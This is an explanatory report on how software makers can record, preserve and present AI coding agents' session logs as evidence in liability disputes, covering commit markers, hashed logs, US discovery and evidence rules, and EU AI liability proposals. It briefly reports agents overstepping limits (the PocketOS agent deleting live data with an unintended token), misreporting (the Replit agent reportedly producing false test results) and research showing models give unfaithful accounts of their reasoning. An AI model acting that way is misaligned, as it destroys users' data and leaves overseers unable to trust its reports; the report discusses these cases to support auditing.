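Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act expressly requires the software maker to keep its coding agent's session logs, so its engineers have to decide what to record. They have to decide before the agent starts work, because most of these records cannot be reconstructed later. Justine Phillips, a lawyer quoted by Baker McKenzie (2026), thinks companies may need to document how they use AI coding tools in order to show that their security was reasonable after a data breach.

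The team can start from the questions that a court or regulator is likely to ask about a faulty update.

| Question | Record | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which code came from an agent? | Marker on the change, list of the agent's lines | The program that runs the agent |
| What was the agent told, and what did it do? | Session log, instruction files | The same program |
| Which agent was it? | Model and configuration versions | The same program |
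| What could it access? | Permission settings | The same program, at the start of each session |
| What did the team test? | Test and scan results | The build system |
| Who approved the change, and on what basis? | Review comments | The reviewer |
| What did customers receive? | Build attestation, software bill of materials, deployment log | The build system and update server |
| What did the maker learn afterwards? | Complaints, alerts and fixes, with times | Support staff and monitoring tools |

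### Marking agent-written code

Developers save their changes in units called commits, usually with a program called Git. Each commit has an author, a date and a message. The simplest way to mark an agent's work is to add a line to the end of the message, such as "Co-authored-by" followed by the agent's name. This marks the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines of code the agent wrote and which the engineer wrote.

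The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, introduced the best-known marking rule in 2026 and dropped it the same year. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes the original rule, which required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag, naming the agent and model version, to changes made with AI help. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled in a mailing-list reply that these details were meant to let developers find the commits a model had influenced if a court ruled against the model over copyright or if it proved prone to certain security faults.

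In *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), the developer Christian Brauner objected that the tags were free advertising for AI companies. The kernel project shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which made it useless for either kind of search.

Few contributors used the tag. Corbet counted it on 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) puts the share at about 10% of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3, although developers believe AI use is much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), the maintainers decided to drop the rule at a meeting in Prague on 8 October.

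The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag. It still requires a human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and it forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit the code. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a change, but in the accompanying letter instead of the permanent history. That may be enough to review the change, but an expert investigating a fault ten years later would have to find the letter.

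Other projects disagree about whether to mark AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of the AI policies it examined in popular open-source projects require disclosure, 4.6% say it is unnecessary and the rest give no explicit guidance. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, analysed the instruction files that projects write for agents. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. For pull requests, more files require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%).

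A software maker should be wary of prohibiting markers that identify AI-written commits. Treude quotes an OpenAI term that forbids customers from representing output as human-generated when it was not. Omitting a marker may not amount to such a representation, but the commit would still name an engineer as the author.

Contributors seldom disclose AI use, even when projects ask them to. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight mainstream scientific projects that request disclosure. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 contained a disclosure. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because some of the other contributors may not have used AI.

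*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that AI sessions wrote all the code in a mathematics project, but only 28.4% of its 2,778 commits were marked as an agent's work. The early sessions ran on developers' own computers under the default Git identities, so Git recorded the developers as the authors.

The software maker can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity and having the server reject any commit from an agent's workspace that lacks a marker. It can't rely on identifying agent-written code later. *Agent or Human?* (2026) advises agent vendors to record attribution at commit time, because detection afterward cannot recover a removed signature.

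#### Recording individual lines

A provenance record shows who or what produced a piece of code, with which tool and from which inputs. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January as a draft for comment, is an open format for such records. It has fields for the tool, the model, the line numbers and a link to the conversation that produced the code. To trace a line, a developer uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks for the line number in that commit's record.

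Most of these fields are optional. Cursor's smallest valid example records only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, not which tool or model it was, so the team should require the other fields in its own projects. The format doesn't specify where to store the records or how to handle commits that developers later combine or rewrite. In *Agent Trace* (April 2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and recommended that others assess the format.

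An alternative, Git AI, takes the agent's own report of which lines it wrote and stores it in Git notes, which are attachments to commits. It stores the conversations elsewhere. Git doesn't copy notes to other computers by default, so the team has to check that they reach the server.

### Recording what the agent was told and could do

The session log should include every prompt, the instruction files in force, the files the agent read, each command with its output, each edit, and each approval with the approver's name. The program that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. If the agent writes a script that changes code, the log should also include copies of the files from before and after the script runs.

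The team should record the exact model version, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", instead of a product name that may later refer to a different model. It should also save the agent's settings. For example, a customer claiming under OpenAI's copyright indemnity may have to show that it had not disabled the relevant safety features.

A list of permissions can mislead if it covers only what the team meant to grant. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted live data with a token that nobody had meant to give it. The team should also scan the agent's workspace for passwords and tokens before each session and save the result. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, consultant Jorge Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable.

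### Recording the tests, the approval and the release

The build system should save the raw results of every test run, including failed ones, and list any tests that the agent changed or deleted. An agent's statement that all tests passed is a poor substitute for these records. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes the Replit incident, in which the agent reportedly generated false test results.

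A reviewer who approves an agent's code should record a reason that others can check, such as "I ran the new code with the sensor unplugged." "Approved" on its own shows only that someone clicked a button. The reviewer should also write down what they did not test, which may prompt them to test it. One open-source project, quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), makes contributors choose one of three descriptions: the AI wrote the code and the contributor checked it, the contributor substantially modified an AI draft, or the contributor led the work. A software maker could add the same choice to its review form.

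An attestation, which is a signed statement about how software was made, can link the approved code to the program inside the customer's device. In-toto is an open format for attestations, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build attestation should contain, including the source commit, the build service and an identifying number for the finished file. At SLSA's first build level, the team only has to produce this information. At the second, a hosted build service must sign it, and at the third, the service must also keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. The third level matters if the agent can edit the build scripts, because a script with access to the key could sign a false statement.

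An expert can then extract the program from a flooded home's controller and look up its attestation to find the exact source code. The software bill of materials lists the components, and the deployment log shows when each controller installed the update. The session log can reveal a component missing from that list, such as when the agent opened a library's file and copied part of it. If the agent reproduced the library's code from its training, there may be no trace.

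### Showing that nobody has altered a record

The software maker could edit a stored log after an accident, so it needs a way to show that it hasn't. The usual method has four steps:

1. The logging system computes a hash of the log, which is a number that serves as a fingerprint. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long, and changing a single character of the log changes about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a different log with the same hash.
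2. The system signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can create it.
3. The system sends the hash to an independent time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the log.
4. Years later, an expert computes the hash again. If it matches the time-stamped one, the log existed at that time and nobody has altered it since.

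The third step prevents backdating. Without it, an employee with the private key could write a new log after the accident and sign that instead.

A long session has many entries, and the system can chain their hashes:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ H(*e*ₙ))

Here *e*ₙ is the latest entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the result for all earlier entries. Altering entry 40 changes the result for that entry and every later one, so time-stamping the last result makes later changes to any entry in the session detectable.

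A valid signature does not show that the log is complete or true. If an engineer runs a test six times and saves only the run that passed, the signature on that result will still be valid. Navneet and Chandra argue that logs must be auditable for truthfulness and completeness, and suggest that a trusted third party may have to do the logging. A simpler check is to number the sessions and compare them with the agent vendor's bill. If the vendor charged for 1,204 sessions and the archive contains 1,198, six are missing.

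Teams should also check whether a tool's hashes are meant to detect tampering. Agent Trace's examples use a fast hash designed to track code that moves within or between files, and a forger could find different code with the same hash. agentdiff, an open-source tool, signs the record for each commit, which protects better against tampering.

### Why re-running the agent is no substitute

Storing only the prompt is not a reliable way to preserve the agent's work, because running the agent again would probably produce different code. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and usually chooses each one partly at random. Even if the setting for randomness is zero, the servers may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model, and the files and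 web pages that the agent read may have changed.

If each of 2,000 tokens had a 99.9% chance of being the same as before, the chance of an identical result would be 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. In practice, one different token can also lead the agent to run a different command and then work from different output.

Re-running the agent can still show how often it makes a certain mistake, though not what it did in December 2028. If 30 of 100 new runs with the same model and settings kept using the old temperature reading, the homeowners could argue that the fault was not a freak accident.

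The team can, however, *replay* a session from a complete log. It starts with the original code, applies the recorded edits in order and checks whether the result matches the commit. If the result doesn't match, the log is missing an edit or someone changed the code outside the session. This check requires no AI model, so it will still work after the vendor has withdrawn the agent.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

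Unlike a test, a machine-checked proof can cover every input within stated limits. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted checker examines each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so the proof's writer doesn't need to be reliable.

Proofs that code meets its specification have long been too expensive for most businesses. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Coding agents that write the proofs as well as the code could lower the cost.

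A team might prove that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof is much stronger than millions of successful tests, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or errors unrelated to memory.

A proof is also only as useful as its specification. Suppose the heating company had specified that the heating must be off whenever the last temperature reading is above the target. The faulty update meets this specification. If the last reading was 20.5 degrees and the target was 20, the heating stays off while the building freezes, and the proof is still correct. But a court would find a defect, because the legal test is whether the software is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

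A better specification would also require frost protection once five minutes have passed without a reading. The two requirements conflict when the last reading was warm and the sensor has stopped responding, so an attempt to prove both would fail and expose the problem. This only works if someone thinks of the second requirement, so the team should keep the specification and its assumptions with the proof, along with the version of the checker, the hash of the code and the name of the person who approved the specification.

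### How long to keep the records

The ten-year limit on EU product liability claims runs separately for each device. If the maker sells the last controller containing the December 2028 update in June 2030, it needs the records of that update until June 2040. It should keep them for about another year, or twelve and a half years in total, because a homeowner may sue on the last day and the court papers may take months to arrive. Article 17 of the Directive extends the limit to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. Such injuries are unlikely with a heating controller but possible with software that controls a radiation machine.

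Storing text logs is cheap. Suppose 50 engineers each run 20 agent sessions a day on 220 working days a year, and each session produces a 5-megabyte log. That makes 220,000 logs, or 1.1 terabytes, a year. At an assumed price of 0.02 euros per gigabyte per month, storing one year's logs costs 264 euros a year, or 3,300 euros over twelve and a half years. Keeping a second copy with another provider doubles the cost.

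Saving a full 2-gigabyte copy of the agent's working environment after every session would be far more expensive. One year's copies would take up 440 terabytes and cost 105,600 euros a year to store. Saving the environment only for versions that the maker releases makes more sense. With two releases a month, one year's copies would take up 48 gigabytes and cost about 12 euros a year to store.

The larger expense may be paying someone to read the logs. If a court orders disclosure of 500 sessions and a lawyer charging 300 euros an hour spends half an hour on each, the bill is 75,000 euros. Indexing the logs by release, file and date would reduce the number of sessions to read.

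The team could keep all sessions that contributed to a release for the full period, including failed attempts at the same task, and delete unrelated experiments after a year. It should put the schedule in writing and has to stop deleting records when a legal dispute is likely. The maker also has to keep the public keys and renew the time stamps before the signing methods become outdated.

#### Privacy and secrets

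Session logs can contain passwords, customers' addresses from bug reports, and engineers' names and working hours. EU data protection law allows a business to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a legitimate purpose. Defending against possible legal claims can be such a purpose, but it hardly justifies keeping a customer's phone number that an agent happened to read. In Germany, the works council may also have a say, because the employer could use the logs to monitor its staff.

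The logging system should remove secrets before it stores or hashes an entry. It can replace a password with a label such as "update server, read-only", so an expert can still see what the agent used. Filters will miss some secrets, so the team should encrypt the archive, restrict who can read it and change any password that appears in a log.

If the team later finds personal data in an entry, the chained hashes let it delete that entry and keep only its hash, H(*e*ₙ), so that an expert can still check all the others. For short entries such as a phone number, the system should add a long random number before hashing and delete that number together with the entry. Otherwise, someone could recover the entry by hashing every possible phone number until one matched.

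### Two records of the heating update

Both records below describe the same update.

| Question | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Which code came from an agent? | Commit in the engineer's name | Commit in the agent's name, lines 212 to 247 of the sensor file |
| What was it told? | "Fix sensor bug" | Full prompt, asking it to stop the controller from crashing when a sensor fails, and the instruction file |
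| Which agent was it? | "AI assistant" | Exact model version and saved settings |
| What could it access? | Nothing recorded | Sensor code and test tools, no access to the update server |
| What did the team test? | "All tests pass", copied from the agent's summary | Build system's results: 412 tests passed, none with a silent sensor |
| Who approved it, and why? | "Looks good" | Engineer's name and comment: "Crash is fixed. Did not try unplugging a sensor." |
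| What did customers receive? | "Version 4.2" | Signed attestation for the update, installation time for each controller |
| What did the maker learn later? | Emails in several inboxes | First complaint at 06:40, read at 07:15, release stopped at 09:00 |

The good record would help the shops prove negligence, because it shows that the engineer knew nobody had unplugged a sensor. But it would help the software maker reject claims from homes whose pipes burst before their controllers installed the update. And if the vendor argued that the engineer had told the agent to keep using old readings, the full prompt would disprove that.

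## Using the agent's records as evidence in court

The engineer's comment "Did not try unplugging a sensor" helps the claimants only if it still exists when they sue, their lawyers obtain it and the judge admits it. Suppose the software maker sold its controllers in a US state, and an insurer that paid for burst pipes in 50 homes sues the maker for 400,000 euros. The insurer could sue in federal court, which hears state-law claims only when the parties are from different states or countries and the claim exceeds 75,000 dollars. A homeowner with an 8,000-euro loss would have to sue in state court, where the rules are similar but not identical.

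### When the software maker must stop deleting

A business must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a discrimination case, the duty began months before the employee filed any complaint, because nearly everyone who worked with her already expected her to sue. Reports of burst pipes in several homes after the same software update would trigger the duty, though one complaint about a cold radiator probably would not.

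The software maker must then tell its staff to keep relevant records and switch off automatic deletion. Agents' logs are easy to forget. In 2025, Claude Code by default deleted the session files on a developer's own computer after 30 days, so a log from 1 December would be gone by New Year, possibly before the insurer had sent its first letter.

### What the insurer can demand

American discovery is broader than disclosure under Article 9 of the EU Directive. The insurer's complaint must describe a plausible claim, but the insurer doesn't need evidence yet. The insurer can then demand any unprivileged material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. This includes material within the software maker's "control", such as logs that the maker has a right to download from the agent vendor's servers.

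The insurer should ask for the original log files, because a printout may omit the exact times and error codes. It has a good case for obtaining the logs of sessions that changed the sensor code, but it would struggle to get those of every session from the past three years, since reviewing just 500 sessions could cost 75,000 euros, almost a fifth of its claim.

The insurer can also subpoena the agent vendor without suing it. The vendor's records, such as complaints about the same model, could show that it knew of a recurring error. The vendor can object that the request is too burdensome or ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential. It may also refuse to hand over its customer's sessions, because the Stored Communications Act bars many online services from disclosing the contents of communications in response to a civil subpoena. Whether the Act covers coding agents is unsettled, so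 the insurer should get the sessions through the software maker, which can download them or consent to their disclosure.

A court can also order a vendor to keep data that the vendor has promised to delete. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times. The newspaper feared that users who had obtained its articles through ChatGPT would erase the evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days and objected that the order made it break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements.

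OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. Magistrate Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. A software maker therefore can't assume that pressing "delete" erases a session. But if its contract says the AI provider won't retain sessions, the software maker's own copy may be the only one.

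### If the log is lost

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. Severe sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. Some courts used to impose them for negligence, but since 2015 even gross negligence has not been enough.

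| What happened to the session log | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Deleted on schedule before anyone expected a lawsuit | No sanction |
| Deleted in January because nobody stopped the schedule, but the vendor has a copy | No sanction under Rule 37(e), as the copy replaces the log |
| Deleted in January, and no copy exists | The jury may hear evidence about the loss, and the maker may have to pay costs |
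| Deleted by a manager to hide a warning from the agent | The judge may tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or decide the case against the maker |

Judges usually have to infer intent from the circumstances. If the sensor session is the only one missing from the archive, it is hard to believe that it was lost by accident.

The rule does not cover records that never existed, so it does not apply when a software maker never logged its agent's sessions. The insurer's lawyer can still ask the engineer in front of the jury why there is no log.

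### Whether conversations with an AI are privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. An ordinary coding session has neither purpose, so the log of the sensor update is not protected. It is harder to determine whether either rule applies when an engineer asks an AI after the accident what went wrong and whether the company is liable.

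Two federal rulings from February 2026 differed on whether material a litigant prepared with AI is protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant charged with fraud had used Claude to prepare documents about his defence and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy gave the defendant no reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT exchanges of a woman who was representing herself in an employment case. He reasoned that AI programs are tools, and that using one does not disclose the work to an opponent.

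The difference may arise partly because Warner was conducting her own case, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without their instructions. The engineer's position falls between the two. The civil work-product rule helps the software maker because it covers material that a party prepares itself, but it does not cover an analysis the company would have needed anyway to fix the bug. The safest course is for the company's lawyer to request the analysis and for the engineer to use an account with confidentiality terms. Even then, the company must disclose the underlying facts, such as which commands the agent ran.

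### Getting the log admitted

The insurer must first show that the log is what the insurer says it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept this. Instead of calling a witness, the insurer can have a qualified person certify that the logging system produces accurate results (Rule 902(13)) or that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes (Rule 902(14)).

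A language model can write a convincing fake log, so a party may claim that its opponent's log is fabricated. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a working draft of Rule 901(c) to handle such claims. The challenger would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee doubts that the rule is needed yet. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. It also lists facts that could support a challenge under the draft, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. A time-stamped hash from before the accident would address most of these problems.

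#### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that it is true. It is generally inadmissible because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker, but there are many exceptions. A session log contains text from people, ordinary software and a language model, and the hearsay rule applies differently to each.

The engineer's prompts and approval comments are statements by a person. The insurer can use them against the software maker because an employee's statements about their work count as the employer's own. To use them in its favour, the software maker needs an exception to the hearsay rule, most likely the one for business records. This covers records that a business routinely makes at the time of the events, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a train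 driver's statement after a crossing accident as such a record, because its main use was in litigation and not in running a railway.

The command outputs and timestamps in an agent's records come from software. The hearsay rule defines a statement as something a *person* expresses, and appeals courts have held that machine-generated data is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), for example, the court held that a marker Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates was not hearsay.

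By the same reasoning, text that a coding agent generates is not hearsay, even if it reads like testimony. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin regards this as a gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains that no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from repeating an AI's conclusion in court, and that Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements. This could work well for coding agents, because the routine parts of a log would probably qualify as business records, while an explanation requested after an accident would meet the same objection as the train driver's statement. Furman's committee, however, thinks the hearsay rule fits AI poorly, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI.

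#### Experts and proposed Rule 707

A jury will need an expert to explain the log. Under Rule 702, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the expert uses an AI tool to analyse 500 sessions, the tool's reliability is part of that test. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply if an engineer with no expertise in AI tells the jury that the agent had identified the sensor routine as the cause.

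Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" that was offered without an expert and would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. It would have covered an agent's diagnosis of the failure, but not a list of commands.

The main objection was that the term was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term includes any computer printout. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law professor Andrea Roth replied that parties can already do so, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union said that such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

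In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence". The new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and allows other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. It also requires advance notice. The accompanying note tells judges to consider what records the system keeps or deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

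The committee did not publish this draft for comment because it wanted to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges must rely on existing rules, including Rule 403, which lets them exclude evidence that is much more likely to mislead a jury than to inform it.

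### Whether an agent can explain its own failure

When a language model is asked about an earlier action, it generates an answer from the text in front of it, such as the log and the user's angry question, rather than remembering the act as a person who confesses does. The answer may be correct, but a false answer that fits the log would look just as plausible. A jury might still find a document like the PocketOS agent's "confession" very persuasive.

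Experiments provide good reason to doubt models' explanations of their own answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for their choice. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers checked mentioned the pattern.

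*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

The reasoning text in a log is somewhat better evidence than a later explanation, because the model wrote it before acting and before anyone was assigning blame. It can still omit the real cause of the action. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The log may also lack the original reasoning, because OpenAI and Anthropic show users only a summary for some models.

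Because of these experiments, a party relying on an agent's account should support it with other evidence, although the experiments used older models and short questions and don't show that a particular agent's account is false. The command log is often enough. If the PocketOS agent wrote that it had deleted the volume without checking what it contained, a lawyer could search the log for a command that checked. The hosting company's server records would independently confirm the deletion, its time and the token used.

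To test a claim about why an agent acted as it did, an expert can change the suspected cause and run the agent again. Suppose the heating company's instruction file contained a line instructing the agent to keep the last reading whenever data was missing. The expert runs the same model 100 times with that line and 100 times without it. If the sensor fault appears in 40 runs with the line and 3 without it, the instruction very probably makes the fault more likely. This result would be much better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

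### The English presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that, in principle, it takes little evidence to rebut the presumption, and the party relying on the computer evidence must then prove its reliability. In practice, a defendant may be unable to find even that much without access to the system's error records.

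In the Post Office scandal, the Post Office prosecuted branch operators for theft and fraud from 1999 because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. It relied on the legal presumption that computers work correctly, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). There were reportedly more than 900 convictions (Mayer Brown, 2025). In December 2019, in a civil case brought by branch operators, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for not disclosing what it knew about Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

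The presumption still applies despite the scandal. The Ministry of Justice sought views on changing it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to the Expert Witness Institute, the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not data that a device merely records. Under that distinction, an agent's explanation of a failure would be covered, but its recorded commands might not be.

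In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. If someone reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment, and that another peer understood from the minister that the government would use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The committee that writes those rules did not discuss the matter at its meeting ten days later, and no reform was known as of early December 2026.

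A claim over the heating update would be a civil case. Mayer Brown states that no equivalent presumption replaced the old civil rule on computer evidence, which Parliament repealed in 1995. Hearsay is also generally admissible in English civil courts, so the parties would argue mainly about how much weight the controller's operating log deserves. If the software maker relied on that log, the homeowner could answer with her screenshots showing an unchanging 20.5 degrees, which suggest that the device was recording its temperature wrongly.

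### The heating log before an American jury

The insurer needs the session log mainly to prove negligence. Its expert can prove that the controller was defective without the log, by unplugging a sensor. The table covers a case in which the software maker kept the good record and a manager asked the agent after the accident to explain what it had done.

| Record | Is it admissible for the insurer? | Weight |
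|---|---|---|
| Engineer's prompt and approval comment | Yes, as the software maker's own statements | High, because they show that the engineer knew of the missing test |
| Commands, edits and test results | Yes, with a certificate for the logging system | High, if replaying the edits produces the released code |
| Agent's summary that all tests passed | Yes, to show what the engineer read | Low as proof that the tests were adequate |
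| Agent's reasoning before the edit | Probably, with an expert to explain its limits | Low as proof of why the agent chose the old reading |
| Agent's explanation after the accident | Doubtful, because it could mislead the jury | Low, unless the code or a test confirms it |

The reasoning text would matter more if it contained a warning that the controller might keep using an old reading. The insurer could offer the warning to show that the engineer had been warned, whether or not the text reflected how the agent reached its decision. The software maker would reply that the warning was on line 900 of a log that nobody opened. The insurer would then need evidence that the engineer saw the warning, or that a careful engineer would have looked for it.

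## Judging the proposals for new AI liability laws

Even if the agent's records are good, the shops in the heating case must still prove negligence in the EU, and the service firm usually recovers nothing without a contract. Legislators in Brussels and Washington have proposed several AI liability laws since 2022. None was in force by early December 2026, and most would do little for these businesses. The proposals mainly address AI that causes harm through its own actions, whereas the heating controller failed because of code that an engineer had approved.

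### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* and its companion, the new Product Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. Unlike its companion, the *AI Liability Directive* was meant to cover "any type of damage and any type of victim", including companies.

The directive would only have changed how claimants prove their case. Each country's negligence law would still have decided what counts as carelessness and which losses a claimant can recover. The shops could claim for their spoiled stock in both France and Germany. The service firm could generally claim for its lost trade in France, where negligence law has no special rule against pure economic loss, but in Germany it would need an exception such as section 823(2).

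Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, once the claimant had made the claim plausible. A claimant could have requested such an order before suing if the company had already refused to disclose the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a district heating network, and a bakery loses its stock when the heating fails. The bakery can't use the Product Liability Directive, but under Article 3 it could have sought the system's logs.

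Article 4 concerned causation. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) mentions a drone operator who ignores the instructions for use. If the drone then flies into a shop window, the shop can prove that the operator ignored the instructions and that the drone broke the window, but it may be unable to prove that ignoring the instructions made the AI steer into the window. The court would have presumed this link if it was reasonably likely, and the operator could have rebutted the presumption by proving another cause.

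#### Would it have covered coding agents?

Article 1, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, limits the disclosure rule to high-risk AI but applies the burden-of-proof rules to any AI system. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, so the shops would have had no right to the session log under Article 3. They could have used Article 4 only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

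Even then, Article 4 fits the heating case badly, because it presumes a link between a company's carelessness and the AI's output. The shops' best allegation is that nobody tested the update with the sensor unplugged, but that omission came after the agent had written the code, so it can't have influenced it. The presumption would better suit an earlier mistake, such as an instruction file that told the agent to keep the last reading whenever data was missing.

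Recital 15 is a bigger obstacle because it excludes cases where an AI system only provided information or advice and a person assessed that output before acting. The software maker would argue that its engineer's approval, however hurried, was such an assessment. The shops could reply that code is not advice, because the controller executes it. If the agent had released the update without anyone's approval, the recital would not have applied.

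The shops might have gained slightly more against the agent vendor. If they proved that the vendor had carelessly ignored the agent's known tendency to drop safety checks, a court could have presumed that this led to the faulty sensor code. That presumption would have helped because outsiders can hardly trace such a link through a language model. But the shops would still have had to prove the carelessness, and Article 3 would not have given them the vendor's internal documents.

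In a September 2024 study for the European Parliament, the law professor Philipp Hacker recommended turning the proposal into a regulation on liability for software in general. This broader law would have suited agent-written code better, because claimants would have had less reason to argue about whether the AI's output or the engineer's approval caused the damage.

#### Why the Commission withdrew it

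The Council of the European Union's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) is a version of the proposal that Commission staff updated in July 2024 to match the final AI Act. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally did so in October 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

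In 2022 the Commission argued that the directive would help European businesses. It cited a survey in which 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as the most relevant external obstacle, and it estimated that common rules would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the AI market. That estimate was open to doubt because companies would still have faced 27 different negligence laws.

### The European dispute of autumn 2026

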